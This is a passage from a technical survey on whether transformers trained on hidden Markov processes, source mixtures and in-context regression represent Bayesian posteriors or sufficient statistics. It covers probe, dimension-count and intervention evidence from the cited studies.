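A smooth warp of the triangle can't be the whole explanation. After BBBA, the exact belief favors the first state over the second, while the sum slightly favors the second. After AAAB, the same happens with the two states exchanged. The two sums differ by less than 0.01 in each coordinate, yet the feedforward layer has to reverse their order and leave a gap of about 0.03. This would be easier if the layer's input indicated which symbol came last, and other directions in the residual stream might carry that information. The activations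 after attention do extend beyond a plane for this process, with 89 percent of their variation in the first two principal components and almost 10 percent in the third.

The additive formula also fails on some other processes, such as the random-random-XOR process, where every third bit is the exclusive-or of the two before it. In this process, no single earlier bit carries any information about the current hidden state, so an observer needs at least two bits together. The formula therefore gives a correction of zero for every symbol except the latest, and a network that only added independent corrections would get no information from older symbols. The transformer that Shai and colleagues trained on this process had to combine symbols in another way.

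### Shortcuts through many steps

A single layer that handles ten symbols at once is an example of a shortcut, a term from *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* by Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022). The paper studies finite automata, machines that move between a fixed number of states by a deterministic rule as they read symbols. A transformer could imitate such a machine by using one layer for each transition, which would take 100 layers for 100 symbols. In a shortcut, the number of layers grows more slowly than the length of the sequence.

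The simplest example is parity, the task of reporting whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. A recurrent machine flips a bit at every 1. A one-layer transformer can instead count the 1s by spreading its attention evenly, then use its feedforward layer to convert the count into "odd" or "even".

For harder automata, the shortcut is to combine transitions instead of states. Exact beliefs for Mess3 show how this works. The belief after four symbols comes from multiplying the starting belief by four matrices, one for each symbol, and dividing by the total. Matrix products can be grouped freely:

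$$T^{(A)}T^{(B)}T^{(C)}T^{(A)}=\bigl(T^{(A)}T^{(B)}\bigr)\bigl(T^{(C)}T^{(A)}\bigr).$$

The first round multiplies the matrices for neighboring symbols in pairs, the next combines the pairs into fours, and so on, so ten symbols take four rounds. *Temporal Parallelization of Inference in Hidden Markov Models* (2021) applies this method, known as a parallel scan, to exact inference. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length. Even the exact belief can therefore be computed without recursion, but this requires multiplying results computed at different positions, and one attention layer followed by one feedforward layer can exchange information between positions only once.

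Depth should therefore limit how long a sequence a transformer can handle. *On Limitation of Transformer for Learning HMMs* (Hu, Liu and Jin, 2024) proves that a number of layers logarithmic in the sequence length is enough to approximate a hidden Markov model, and finds a relation between depth and the longest sequences that transformers learned effectively. For automata, *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that some transformer with d layers can handle every string of up to 2^((d−9)/4) symbols. The guaranteed length is 16 symbols for 25 layers and doubles with every four layers added.

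Trained networks often need fewer layers than that. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs predicted more than 99 percent of the states correctly on new sequences. Training used at most a million sequences, but even a two-symbol alphabet allows about 10^30, so a memorized table of histories can't explain the result.

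The networks probably still relied on stored answers of another kind. Their accuracy on parity dropped when the test sequences contained a number of 1s that was rare in training, and dropped sharply on longer sequences. LSTMs stayed perfect on both tests. Liu and colleagues think it likely that attention counts the 1s by a general rule but the feedforward layer memorizes whether each count is odd or even. The feedforward layer would then resemble the state table for the coin, which has no entry for a new count.

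*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* gives a theory of when such failures happen. Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) determined exactly which regular languages, the sets of strings that finite automata can recognize, a program can express through layers of counting. Earlier work had linked this class of languages to the tasks that transformers can still do on strings longer than those in training. In tests with training strings of up to 50 symbols and test strings of up to 150, membership in the class predicted success better than previous classifications. Parity falls outside the class, as does the task of remembering which of two symbols appeared most recently, however many neutral symbols follow it.

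The additive belief on Mess3 should generalize to sequences longer than those in training better than a parity count does. A count grows with the sequence, so longer inputs produce values outside the range the feedforward layer was trained on. The additive belief stays within fixed limits because its corrections fade with distance. With ζ = 0.55, a symbol ten steps back has less than 0.3 percent of its original effect. Piotrowski and colleagues' networks can't be used to test this on longer sequences, because they learned a separate vector for each position and have none for positions beyond their training length.

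Transformers also learn shortcuts on other tasks, which changes what one should look for inside them. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained transformers to report the order of a set of objects after a series of rearrangements. They changed the first rearrangement, then restored the original activations for the first few positions at one layer, and checked whether the original answer came back. The number of positions they had to restore would grow steadily with depth if a network worked through the rearrangements one by one, but exponentially if it grouped them as a parallel scan does. They found the exponential pattern and no evidence of step-by-step simulation. Some networks first computed a parity that ruled out half of the possible answers, then used a scan for the rest.

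In a scan, the intermediate vectors hold the combined effect of several recent rearrangements, but not the resulting order of the objects. A similar network trained on Mess3 would hold products of transition matrices in its middle layers. A probe for beliefs in those layers might find nothing, even though the network used a fully general rule.

Transformers don't find a shortcut for every version of these tasks. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) turned the rearrangement task into next-token prediction on program traces that occasionally print the state. Transformers failed on this version, while recurrent networks with a linear update rule succeeded.

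### Whether a parallel sum is updating

The attention stage in Piotrowski and colleagues' networks counts as explicit updating because one rule covers all histories. About 30 value vectors and one pattern of weights determine, to a good approximation, what attention computes for all 88,572 sequences of one to ten symbols, since there are only 30 combinations of symbol and position.

The sum doesn't even differ from step-by-step updating in its results. One can also compute it with the recursion

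$$r_d-\pi=\zeta\,(r_{d-1}-\pi)+(b_{z_d}-\pi),$$

which shrinks the previous correction and adds a new one. For AB, this takes (0.600, 0.200, 0.200) to (0.480, 0.260, 0.260) and then to (0.347, 0.527, 0.127), the same answer as before. A recurrent network could follow this rule one symbol at a time, and attention gets the same result in a single pass. What sets both apart from a Bayesian is that the new correction is always the same size, whatever the observer already believed.

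There is weaker evidence of updating in the feedforward stage, which turns the approximate belief into an almost exact one. This stage might use a smooth function that works for any sum, or it might have learned separate corrections for the regions that training covered, as the parity networks seem to have memorized the answer for each count. Training probably included nearly all the sequences that Piotrowski and colleagues examined. If the training sequences had ten symbols, 15 million symbols would make 1.5 million sequences, or about 25 copies of each possible sequence. The analysis also compares predicted and observed quantities without intervening on the network. Replacing the learned weights and value vectors with the theoretical ones would show whether the network's predictions depend on anything else in the attention layer. To test the feedforward layer, one could withhold from training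 every sequence whose sum falls in one part of the triangle, and check whether the network corrects those sums accurately.

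## Transformers trained on several sources at once

The transformers trained on Mess3 each learned a single process, so they had a hidden state to infer but no task. Meta-training adds a task, but a hidden Markov model covers this case too, because the task, like the bias of a coin, is simply a hidden state that never changes during a sequence. Ray, Riechers and Shai (2026), in *The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition*, used this idea to predict how a transformer should arrange its activations when its training data come from two sources. ("Nonergodic" here means that no single sequence, however long, shows the statistics of the whole mixture.)

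### Which source, and which state

They build the mixture by placing the matrices of two Mess3 processes as blocks on the diagonal of a larger matrix and filling the rest with zeros. The process starts in either block with probability 1/2 and can't leave it. The belief covers six hidden states, three for each source, and the usual update equation gives it two parts:

$$\eta=(w_1b_1,\;w_2b_2),\qquad w_c'=\frac{w_c\,p_c}{w_1p_1+w_2p_2}.$$

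The weight w_c is the posterior probability that source c is active, and b_c is the belief about that source's state, given that it is active. Each b_c updates as if its source were the only one. The sources affect each other only through the weights, which depend on p_c, the probability of the observed symbol under each source's forecast.

For example, let source 1 have α = 0.6 and x = 0.15, and source 2 have α = 0.85 and x = 0.05. Under both sources, each possible first symbol has probability 1/3, so the first symbol provides no evidence about which source is active. After an A, the probability of another A is 0.392 under source 1 and 0.674 under source 2, so a second A is evidence for source 2. The probability of a B after an A is 0.304 under source 1 and 0.163 under source 2, so a B is evidence for source 1.

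| Symbols so far | Weights | Entries for source 1 | Entries for source 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500, 0.500 | 0.300, 0.100, 0.100 | 0.425, 0.038, 0.038 |
| AA | 0.368, 0.632 | 0.270, 0.049, 0.049 | 0.616, 0.008, 0.008 |
| AB | 0.651, 0.349 | 0.206, 0.334, 0.111 | 0.124, 0.207, 0.018 |

The three entries for one source can be plotted as a point in space. When the source's weight is one, the point lies in the ordinary Mess3 triangle. As the weight falls, the triangle shrinks toward the origin, so the points for all weights fill a cone with a triangular cross-section. The other source's triangle grows as this one shrinks, so a belief at the wide end of one cone is at the tip of the other. As the context gets longer, the belief usually moves to the wide end of one cone, although some long sequences fit both sources about equally well.

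### The cones in a trained network

Ray and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on sequences of 127 symbols from such a mixture. A linear map from its residual stream recovered the six entries on held-out contexts with an R² of about 0.985, compared with about 0.45 for an untrained network. The cones appeared during training, and the map's error fell along with the prediction loss in every layer after the first.

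This is better evidence for a stored posterior than the single-process result. A probe on one Mess3 process may recover only the forecast, but here the belief varies in five dimensions and the forecast in only two. The test histories were new. There are about 4 × 10^60 sequences of 127 symbols, and training used about 23 million, so the network can't have stored an answer for each history. It could still have stored answers for the last few symbols. That would give a fairly accurate belief about the state, because old evidence about the state loses relevance, but it wouldn't work for the source, where old evidence stays relevant. But the R² pools the two parts of the belief, so it doesn't show how accurately the network tracks each one.

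Ray and colleagues point out that a network could hold the same information in the same five dimensions by storing the weight separately from each source's unscaled belief. A linear map would then fit less well, because the cones use the product of the two. Suppose the weight is equally often 0.1 and 0.9, and a source's beliefs have a total variance of 0.3 and are independent of the weight. The best linear map from the separate quantities would then leave about 27 percent of the variation in that source's entries unexplained. The actual map left about 1.5 percent unexplained, so the network probably holds the products, though it might hold the separate quantities as well.

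The cones were clearest when training started from small weights, so the form of the belief depends on the training setup as well as the data. Ray and colleagues also read the belief without editing it. On the original Mess3 network, a least-squares probe read beliefs almost perfectly from directions that had no effect on the output, and the same could be true of the cones. If the network uses them, raising one source's weight in the belief at an early layer and position should shift later forecasts toward that source.

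### Learning in context from many coins

In-context learning is the improvement in a network's forecasts as it reads more of a sequence with its weights fixed. One possible explanation is that the network infers the source. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, argue that in-context learning follows from minimizing the loss. A network with the lowest possible total loss makes ideal forecasts at every position, so its loss at each position is the average uncertainty about the next symbol given all the earlier ones. For a stationary process, whose statistics are the same at every position, that average can't rise as the context grows. The network's forecasts must therefore improve with context whenever earlier symbols carry extra information about later ones.

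On a particular task, though, the network's predictions can get worse before they improve. Riechers and colleagues trained transformers on mixtures of N coins with evenly spaced biases and tested them on the fair one. A first head raises the ideal forecast for another head from 0.5 to 0.583 with three coins, and to 0.656 with 29. Since the coin is fair, the expected loss on the next toss rises from 0.693 nats to 0.707 with three coins and 0.744 with 29. It falls again only after enough tosses to show that the coin is roughly fair. The trained transformers followed the predicted curves, so their performance on a fair coin depended on which other coins were in the training data.

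As the number of coins grows, the excess loss after ℓ tosses, measured against a predictor that is told the bias and averaged over all the coins, approaches 1/(2ℓ). At that rate, doubling the context halves the excess. The total excess over a sequence has a fixed upper bound for any finite set of coins, but terms of 1/(2ℓ) add up to about half the logarithm of the sequence length, which grows without limit.

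The loss curves can't show whether a network stores a posterior over the coins. For 29 coins, that posterior is a list of 29 weights, but the list depends only on the numbers of heads and tails, h and t. The weight of a coin with bias p is proportional to p^h(1−p)^t, and its logarithm is h log p + t log(1−p), up to a constant shared by all the coins. A network could keep the two counts and compute the weights in a late layer, or it could get the forecast directly from the counts with a formula or a state table. If the biases fill a continuous range, no finite list can hold a separate weight for every coin. Ray and colleagues leave open whether models store such beliefs or compute them from running counts.

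Another experiment by Riechers and colleagues shows how a transformer might work without storing a posterior at most positions. One source produces text about Mr. Dursley and the other about Mr. Wonka, with the same filler words, so the first name to appear identifies the active source. Transformers can handle this with induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. After "Mr.", such a head can retrieve the name from the earlier text, so the positions in between don't need to carry it. A recurrent network has to keep that information in its memory. Yet both kinds of network showed a sudden drop in loss during training and ended with nearly the same loss at every position.

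### States that are not probabilities

Some processes have no finite set of hidden states over which a network could store a posterior. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, start from the fact that the belief update equation still works if some matrix entries are negative, as long as every sequence gets a non-negative probability. The vector it updates is then no longer a list of probabilities, but it still determines the probability of every future sequence.

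One of their examples, the Bloch Walk, has four symbols, 0 to 3, and a state given by two numbers, u and v, that start at zero. With the parameters they used, the forecasts are

$$P(0),P(1)=0.25\pm0.069\,v,\qquad P(2),P(3)=0.25\pm0.069\,u,$$

with the plus sign for the first symbol of each pair. Seeing a 0 moves (u, v) to (0, 0.275), which makes another 0 more likely than a 1. If a 2 comes next, the state moves to (0.275, −0.264), and now a 1 is more likely than a 0. The states lie in a disk, which is a slice through the ball of possible states of a qubit, the basic unit of quantum memory. A single qubit can generate this process, but no hidden Markov model with finitely many states can. One can draw a triangle around the disk, but its corners can't serve as hidden states because some of their probabilities would have to be negative. Another example, the Moon process, is beyond any finite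 quantum system, although two numbers are again enough to describe its state.

Transformers and three kinds of recurrent network learned these processes from sequences of eight symbols. Linear maps from their combined layers recovered the predicted states closely, while maps from untrained networks did not. For transformers and LSTMs, Riechers and colleagues compared the angles between recovered states with the true angles and found an R² of 0.99 to 1.00. When they tried to recover the beliefs of a classical model that remembers only the last three symbols, the R² was 0.36 to 0.56. This requires no quantum hardware, since activations are real numbers and can be negative. However, it does not make networks a substitute for quantum computers, because describing a system of n qubits may take up to 4^n numbers.

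The comparison rules out only one classical approximation, and that approximation also did worse on Mess3 (0.50 to 0.88), which is itself classical. Probes on the Bloch Walk and the Moon process may be reading only the forecast, because the forecast determines the state in both processes. On the Bloch Walk, the difference between P(0) and P(1) gives v, and the difference between P(2) and P(3) gives u.

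Another process, FRDN, avoids this problem because its state varies in three dimensions and its forecast in only one. Riechers and colleagues report a close fit there too. But one of FRDN's two symbols resets the state completely, so the state then depends only on how many times the other symbol has appeared since the reset. Sequences of up to eight symbols can reach at most 16 states, which would fit in a small table.

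If the networks do use these states, they store a sufficient statistic but not a posterior over hidden states. Simplex notes that such states play the same role in prediction as ordinary probabilities but are harder to interpret.

### Several processes running side by side

When several processes run at the same time, their numbers of hidden states multiply, rather than adding up as they do in a mixture, where only one source is active. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained transformers on three Mess3 processes and two Bloch Walks running in parallel. At each step, every process emits a sub-symbol, and the network receives one of 432 symbols, each representing a different combination of sub-symbols.

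Three numbers describe the state of each of the five parts, so a joint belief has 3^5 = 243 entries. One constraint on these entries (for ordinary probabilities, that they sum to one) reduces the joint belief to 242 dimensions. Separate beliefs about each part need only two dimensions each, or ten in total. This factored form loses no information when the parts are independent, because the joint belief is then the product of the separate ones.

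A linear probe for each part's belief would succeed on either form, because summing the right entries of a joint belief gives the belief about one part. Shai and colleagues therefore counted how many dimensions held 95 percent of the variance in the activations. The theory predicts 10 for the factored form and 135 for the joint form. The count was about 100 before training, fell below 10 early in training, and settled at 11. That network's residual stream had only 120 dimensions, too few for the joint belief, but networks with 480 also learned the factored form.

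They also varied one part's sub-symbols while holding the other four parts fixed. The two main directions of change in the activations were nearly perpendicular to those for every other part. Even the symbol embeddings were organized by sub-symbol, although nothing in the data marks which symbols share one.

The way transformers produce forecasts could also explain this result. When the parts are independent, the probability of a symbol is the product of five sub-symbol probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum of five terms. The output layer adds up scores before the softmax, so it needs only a few numbers from each part. Shai and colleagues note that in these processes each part's forecast determines its belief. A network that represented only its forecast of the next symbol could therefore show much the same dimensions and directions.

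Factoring also makes lookup tables more plausible. There are about 10^21 possible sequences of eight symbols, far too many to store. A single part has at most 65,536 sequences of sub-symbols, so a network could in principle store a separate table for each part.

### When the parts are not independent

Shai and colleagues next arranged the parts in a chain, so that each part's behavior depended on the sub-symbol from the part before it. The observed symbol reveals all five sub-symbols, so the beliefs about each part can still be updated separately without losing information. The network again settled at about ten dimensions.

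They then replaced some of the symbols with random ones, which makes the factored form inexact. Suppose, for example, that two parts are each equally likely to be in state 0 or 1, and each emits its state. With probability 0.8 the observer sees the true pair, and otherwise one of the four pairs at random. After the observer sees (1, 1), the probability is 0.85 that both states are 1 and 0.05 for each of the other three combinations. Each part on its own is in state 1 with probability 0.90. Multiplying these separate beliefs gives a probability of 0.01 that both parts are in state 0, when the correct value is 0.05. The factored form leaves out the fact that if one part's symbol is wrong, the other's is probably noise too.

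At every noise level tested, up to a 50 percent chance of replacement, the activations first collapsed to about ten dimensions within hundreds of training steps. With noise of 5 percent or less, they stayed close to the noise-free pattern. At 10 percent or more, they later spread into more dimensions, but even at 50 percent the final pattern was closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one.

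Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a built-in bias toward factoring. The early collapse could also occur without such a bias if the separate beliefs provide most of the available improvement in forecasts, since gradient descent would then learn them first. The dimension count could also miss correlations between the parts if the network represented them in directions with little variance. Either way, for much of training these networks seem to approximate the posterior with separate beliefs about the parts.

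The architecture affects how compact that approximation is. On the five independent parts, a simple recurrent network with 32 units per layer used about 10 dimensions, but one with 64 units used about 16. LSTMs already spread their activations over more dimensions at 32 units.

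## Probes for the hidden task in regression and hypothesis testing

A transformer trained on a mixture of hidden Markov sources has to infer which of a few sources is active. For in-context linear regression, the hidden task is a weight vector w of real numbers, which stays fixed within a sequence and changes between sequences. Each sequence consists of example pairs (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, where each input x is a random vector and each target is y = w·x plus noise. The network predicts each target before seeing it. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) used this setup with 20-dimensional inputs and no noise, which makes ordinary least squares the best predictor. With noise, the best predictor also has to take the task prior into account.

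### The Bayesian estimate

Suppose the prior over w is Gaussian, with mean zero and variance τ² in every direction, and the noise has variance σ². Let X be the matrix whose rows are the inputs so far, and y the column of their targets. The log posterior is the log likelihood plus the log prior, and collecting the terms that contain w gives

$$\log p(w\mid X,y)=-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\Big[w^\top(X^\top X+\lambda I)\,w-2\,w^\top X^\top y\Big]+\text{const},\qquad \lambda=\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}.$$

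A log density that is quadratic in w belongs to a Gaussian, and completing the square gives its mean and covariance:

$$\hat w=(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y,\qquad \Sigma=\sigma^2(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}.$$

The mean is the ridge regression estimate, with λ as the penalty. The data enter only through XᵀX and Xᵀy, so these are the sufficient statistics. Like the coin's two counts, they are running sums. Each new example adds xxᵀ to the first and yx to the second, and the order of the examples doesn't matter. In eight dimensions they contain 44 distinct numbers, however long the sequence is.

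Most of these experiments train the network on squared error, and the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is ŵ·x. This prediction requires only the point estimate ŵ, but updating ŵ one example at a time also requires the covariance Σ. In one dimension, with τ² = 1 and σ² = 0.25, the single example (1, 1) gives an estimate of 0.8 with variance 0.20, while the single example (2, 1.7) gives the same estimate with variance 0.06. If the next example is (1, 0), the first estimate falls to 0.44 and the second only to 0.65. A recurrent network that kept only ŵ could not make both updates correctly, but a transformer could, because it still has access to the earlier examples.

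### What the early probes recovered

In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) were among the first to look for such quantities inside a trained network. Their main transformer had 16 layers and read 40 pairs per sequence. On noiseless eight-dimensional problems, its predictions closely matched least squares. With fewer than eight examples, many weight vectors fit the data exactly, and the network behaved as if it were using the shortest one, which is the Bayesian choice under a prior centered on zero. When they added noise to the training data, the ridge parameter that best described the network was the Bayesian value σ²/τ² at every noise level they tried.

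They then froze a network trained on four-dimensional problems and fitted probes to each layer. One set of probes was trained to recover Xᵀy and another to recover the least-squares weight vector. Each probe averaged the activations across positions using fixed, learned weights, then passed the result through either a linear map or a small network with one hidden layer. Xᵀy became readable around layer 7 and the weight vector around layer 12, the order in which one would compute them. The nonlinear probes recovered both quantities more accurately than the linear ones.

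A flexible probe might do some of the computing itself. The late appearance of the weight vector is some evidence against this, since a probe that could solve the regression problem alone should have succeeded as soon as the examples were available. As a control, Akyürek and colleagues trained a second transformer on sequences in which every weight was always 1, then probed it on the original data. The probes did significantly worse, so the readable quantities come from learning to do regression, not from the architecture alone. But this control is weak, because the second network could predict each output by adding up the input's coordinates, without using earlier examples. Controls with shuffled labels instead test what the probe can memorize. Akyürek and colleagues also did not intervene on the activations, so their results don't show that the network uses what the probes found.

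### A stored list of tasks

The Gaussian prior assumes that training draws a new weight vector for every sequence. Suppose instead that training reuses a fixed list of M weight vectors, w₁ to w_M, each equally likely. The posterior is then a set of M probabilities, and the best estimate is the average of the list under those probabilities:

$$\hat w=\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\,w_i,\qquad p_i\propto\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j-w_i\cdot x_j)^2\Big).$$

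The difference between the list predictor and ridge regression shows up on tasks outside the list. Suppose the list contains only the one-dimensional weights −1 and 1, with σ² = 0.25 as before, and the true weight is 0.5. After the example (1, 0.5), the weight 1 is about 55 times as probable as −1, so the list estimate is 0.96, while ridge regression gives 0.40. With more examples of the same kind, the ridge estimate approaches the true weight of 0.5, while the list estimate approaches 1.

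A network that does this uses a kind of lookup, but it stores tasks rather than answers for whole histories. A table of histories would be useless here because the inputs are real numbers, like the Gaussian draws, and almost never repeat. The list predictor computes its probabilities by the same rule for any history, so it is a case of explicit updating. Its prior rules out new tasks, so failing on them is correct given that prior.

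The two predictors use the same statistics. Expanding the square in the formula for p_i leaves only XᵀX, Xᵀy and a term that cancels because it is the same for every task. Finding Xᵀy with a probe therefore doesn't show whether a network has learned a list of tasks or a general solution. Testing the network on new tasks can distinguish the two.

### How many tasks it took

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, ran this test in eight dimensions, with 16 examples per sequence. They trained transformers on lists of up to about a million weight vectors, then tested them on new vectors from the same Gaussian distribution as the list. With up to about 64 vectors on the list, the network performed like the list predictor, doing very well on those vectors and poorly on new ones. With longer lists,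 its predictions moved toward those of ridge regression, although the list predictor would still have had a lower training loss.

Training on more sequences from the same list revealed a threshold. For lists of up to 2^14 (16,384) tasks, the extra training moved the network toward the list predictor, as expected, but with 2^15 or more it made the network more like ridge regression. On tasks halfway between pairs of stored ones, the network did no better than the list predictor when there were 32 stored tasks, but as well as ridge regression when there were 2^15. A version of the list predictor that blurred each stored task into a small Gaussian cloud, with the best possible amount of blur, still did worse than the network on new tasks, so imprecise memory of the list doesn't explain the network's success.

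Limited capacity might explain the threshold. A smaller transformer had its threshold between 2^11 and 2^12 tasks. By the usual count for this architecture, the main network has about 1.57 million weights in its layers and the smaller one about 197,000. At the upper end of each network's threshold range, a list of the training tasks would contain 262,144 numbers for the main network and 32,768 for the smaller one, which is exactly a sixth of the weights in both cases. But that may be a coincidence, because widening the main network did not raise its threshold. The threshold also rose only in proportion to the dimension, from about 2^14 tasks in 8 dimensions to about 2^16 in 32, while the number of tasks needed to cover the space grows exponentially with dimension.

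Raventós and colleagues called the behavior above the threshold non-Bayesian because the true training prior was the list. One can equally call it Bayesian inference with a different prior, the Gaussian from which the list was drawn. Both solutions use a general rule to turn examples into an estimate, which matters more for the question of updating than the label does.

### Why a network would prefer the worse solution

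Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain why training would produce a solution that is not optimal for the training data. They describe the network's forecast as a weighted average of a memorizing predictor, which uses the list, and a generalizing predictor, which uses the full distribution behind it. Training shifts the weight between the two. The log odds in favor of the memorizing predictor after N training steps are

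$$\eta=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\ln 2\,\big(K_{\text{mem}}^{\beta}-K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\big).$$

Here ΔL is the amount by which memorizing lowers the average training loss. K_mem and K_gen measure the complexity of the two predictors. Wurgaft and colleagues estimate each one by compressing the code and data the predictor needs and taking the smallest file size. The memorizing predictor has to include its list of tasks, so its complexity grows with the number of tasks. The constants α, β and γ are fitted to the network's forecasts.

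The complexity term dominates at the start of training, so the network favors the simpler, generalizing predictor. The loss term grows with training and can eventually overtake the complexity term. This explains what earlier researchers called transient generalization, in which a network can handle new tasks at first but later loses the ability. Setting η to zero gives the time of the switch. If α were 0.5, doubling the ratio of the complexity term to γΔL would quadruple that time. More tasks raise the complexity and usually shrink ΔL, so the switch comes disproportionately later.

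Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on linear regression, classification, and predicting the colors of balls drawn from an urn. In the urn task, the generalizing predictor works like the coin formula, adding one to the count of each color. They fitted the formula's three constants on some combinations of training time and number of tasks, then used it to predict the networks' forecasts on other combinations. On regression, the formula's predictions explained an average of 97 percent of the variation in the networks' forecasts across 72 sets of conditions. Wider networks memorized more, and their fitted penalty on complexity was smaller.

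This is a strong result for a formula with three free constants, but it describes only the network's behavior. A network can produce forecasts equal to a weighted average of two predictors without containing two predictors and a weight. The measure of complexity is also crude, as Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge, because a predictor that compresses well may still be hard for a transformer to implement.

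The two studies also disagree about what happens when there are many training tasks. Raventós and colleagues saw a change in how training proceeds beyond the threshold, and their smaller networks kept approaching ridge regression even when trained four times as long. In the urn task, Wurgaft and colleagues saw a slow drift toward memorizing even with many tasks. By Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, the threshold is only the point where the switch to memorizing takes longer than the experiment. No finite run can rule out a later switch, though under the formula the time to switch can approach infinity when the two predictors make nearly the same forecasts.

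### Separate subspaces for known and new tasks

In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) looked for both solutions inside a single network. They trained small transformers on rolls of six-sided dice with unknown biases, on linear regression in six dimensions, and on Markov chains, where the probabilities of the next symbol depend on the current symbol.

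A task vector here is the average activation late in sequences from one task, minus the average over all tasks. With three training tasks, the three vectors form the corners of a triangle. If the network represents a posterior over the tasks, each activation should be the sum of an overall mean, a vector for the current symbol, and the task vectors weighted by their posterior probabilities. This held closely in the middle layers. In one middle layer of the Markov-chain network, the weights that best fitted the activations explained 98 percent of the variation in the true posterior on held-out data. When random vectors replaced the task vectors, the weights explained 16 percent.

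Yan and colleagues also replaced the weights on the triangle's corners with random ones and compared the network's forecasts with those implied by the new weights. The edit reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two from 0.11 to 0.03 on dice and from 0.23 to 0.06 on Markov chains, and it reduced the root-mean-square error in regression from 2.8 to 1.1. When they assigned every weight to the wrong corner, the divergence on Markov chains was still 0.20. The later layers therefore use the position within the triangle, and each corner stands for a particular task.

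The training mixture was changed to get both solutions in one network. Three major tasks supplied 90 percent of the sequences, and up to 1,024 minor tasks shared the other 10 percent. Test tasks were new draws from the same task distribution. With few minor tasks, the network's forecasts were closer to those of a Bayesian predictor whose prior was the list of training tasks, and with many, they were closer to those of one whose prior was the full task distribution.

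The triangle of major tasks can't represent all new tasks, because it lies in a plane and the bias of a six-sided die can vary in five dimensions. Yan and colleagues prove a general form of this argument. It implies that activations on new tasks must leave the plane, but it doesn't determine the direction. In networks trained with many minor tasks, these activations were nearly perpendicular to the plane. The networks learned this separation, since the activations started out largely inside the plane and left it during training. The final angle alone wouldn't show learning, because a random direction in 128 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any given plane.

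The best evidence comes from impairing each subspace separately. In one intervention, Yan and colleagues subtracted the part of each activation in the task plane. In the other, they used held-out data from the minor tasks to find a small set of important directions perpendicular to the plane, then reversed each activation's component along those directions by subtracting more than the whole of it. They measured the damage as a share of what the network had gained from context, so 100 percent means the network lost the whole benefit.

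| Task family | Task plane impaired: major tasks | Task plane impaired: new tasks | Perpendicular directions impaired: major tasks | Perpendicular directions impaired: new tasks | Random perpendicular directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211.1% | 12.1% | 4.0% | 95.8% | 2.9% |
| Markov chains | 132.0% | 13.1% | 2.1% | 99.6% | 3.0% |
| Linear regression | 83.6% | −1.0% | 3.0% | 85.4% | 1.9% |

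Each intervention destroyed most or all of one ability and left the other nearly intact. This rules out a single shared estimate for both known and new tasks, at least in the middle layers. The search for the second subspace considered only directions perpendicular to the first, so the table is not evidence that the two are perpendicular. The results do suggest that the network handles rare training tasks like new ones, since new tasks depend on the directions found with the rare tasks. Those directions also linearly encode running statistics of the context. For the dice, these statistics are the counts of each face, so the network seems to rely on something close to a sufficient statistic for new tasks.

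In the Markov chain experiments, the minor tasks together made up a fixed 10 percent of the data, so adding more of them left less data for each. When Yan and colleagues instead kept the data per task constant, the network stayed with the list solution for up to 256 minor tasks, the most they could test this way. With the fixed share, it switched away from that solution at about 150. Widening the network from 32 to 512 units moved the switch from about 32 tasks to about 390 but never removed it. In the dispute about thresholds, the constant-data result supports Wurgaft and colleagues' view that how often a network sees each task matters, not just the number of tasks. But the order of events was different in Yan and colleagues' networks, which were closer to the list solution early in training and moved away from it later when there were many tasks. This is probably because three tasks made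 up 90 percent of the data, so learning those three improved predictions immediately.

### When the network keeps the history

One of Yan and colleagues' tasks had a different outcome. Each hidden task was a balanced string of 20 brackets, which appeared in order among random digits. If all 16,796 such strings are equally likely, the chance that the next bracket opens depends only on how many brackets have appeared and how many are still open. After seven brackets, for example, there are 35 possible orders in which they could have appeared, but only four possible numbers of open brackets.

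The network did not reduce its activations to the number of open brackets. At a given position in the string, that number left 58 to 84 percent of the variation in activations unexplained, while the full sequence of brackets left about 3 percent. If training used all the strings equally often, the network kept a much more detailed record than it needed, because a compact summary of the context existed, although Yan and colleagues present this as a case without one. The later layers could still apply a general rule to this record, so the record alone does not make the network a lookup table. But it shows that a transformer can predict nearly optimally without compressing its history into a minimal statistic.

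### The likelihood ratio and its transformations

Chaudhry and Gadkari (2026), in *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers*, gave a two-layer transformer a task with a yes-or-no answer. Each sequence contains 32 points in 16 dimensions, labeled by class, and one unlabeled point x. The network has to say which class x belongs to. If the distributions of the two classes were known, the best decision would depend only on the log-likelihood ratio,

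$$\Lambda(x)=\log\frac{p(x\mid H_1)}{p(x\mid H_0)},$$

where H₁ and H₀ are the hypotheses that x comes from class 1 or class 0. In one version of the task, the classes have the same spread but different centers, k + μ and k − μ, so Λ(x) = 2μ·(x − k). In the other, both classes are centered on zero but have different standard deviations, σ₁ and σ₀. Then

$$\Lambda(x)=8\log\frac{\sigma_0^2}{\sigma_1^2}+\frac{\|x\|^2}{2}\Big(\frac{1}{\sigma_0^2}-\frac{1}{\sigma_1^2}\Big).$$

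The network therefore needs a linear statistic in one task and the squared length of x in the other.

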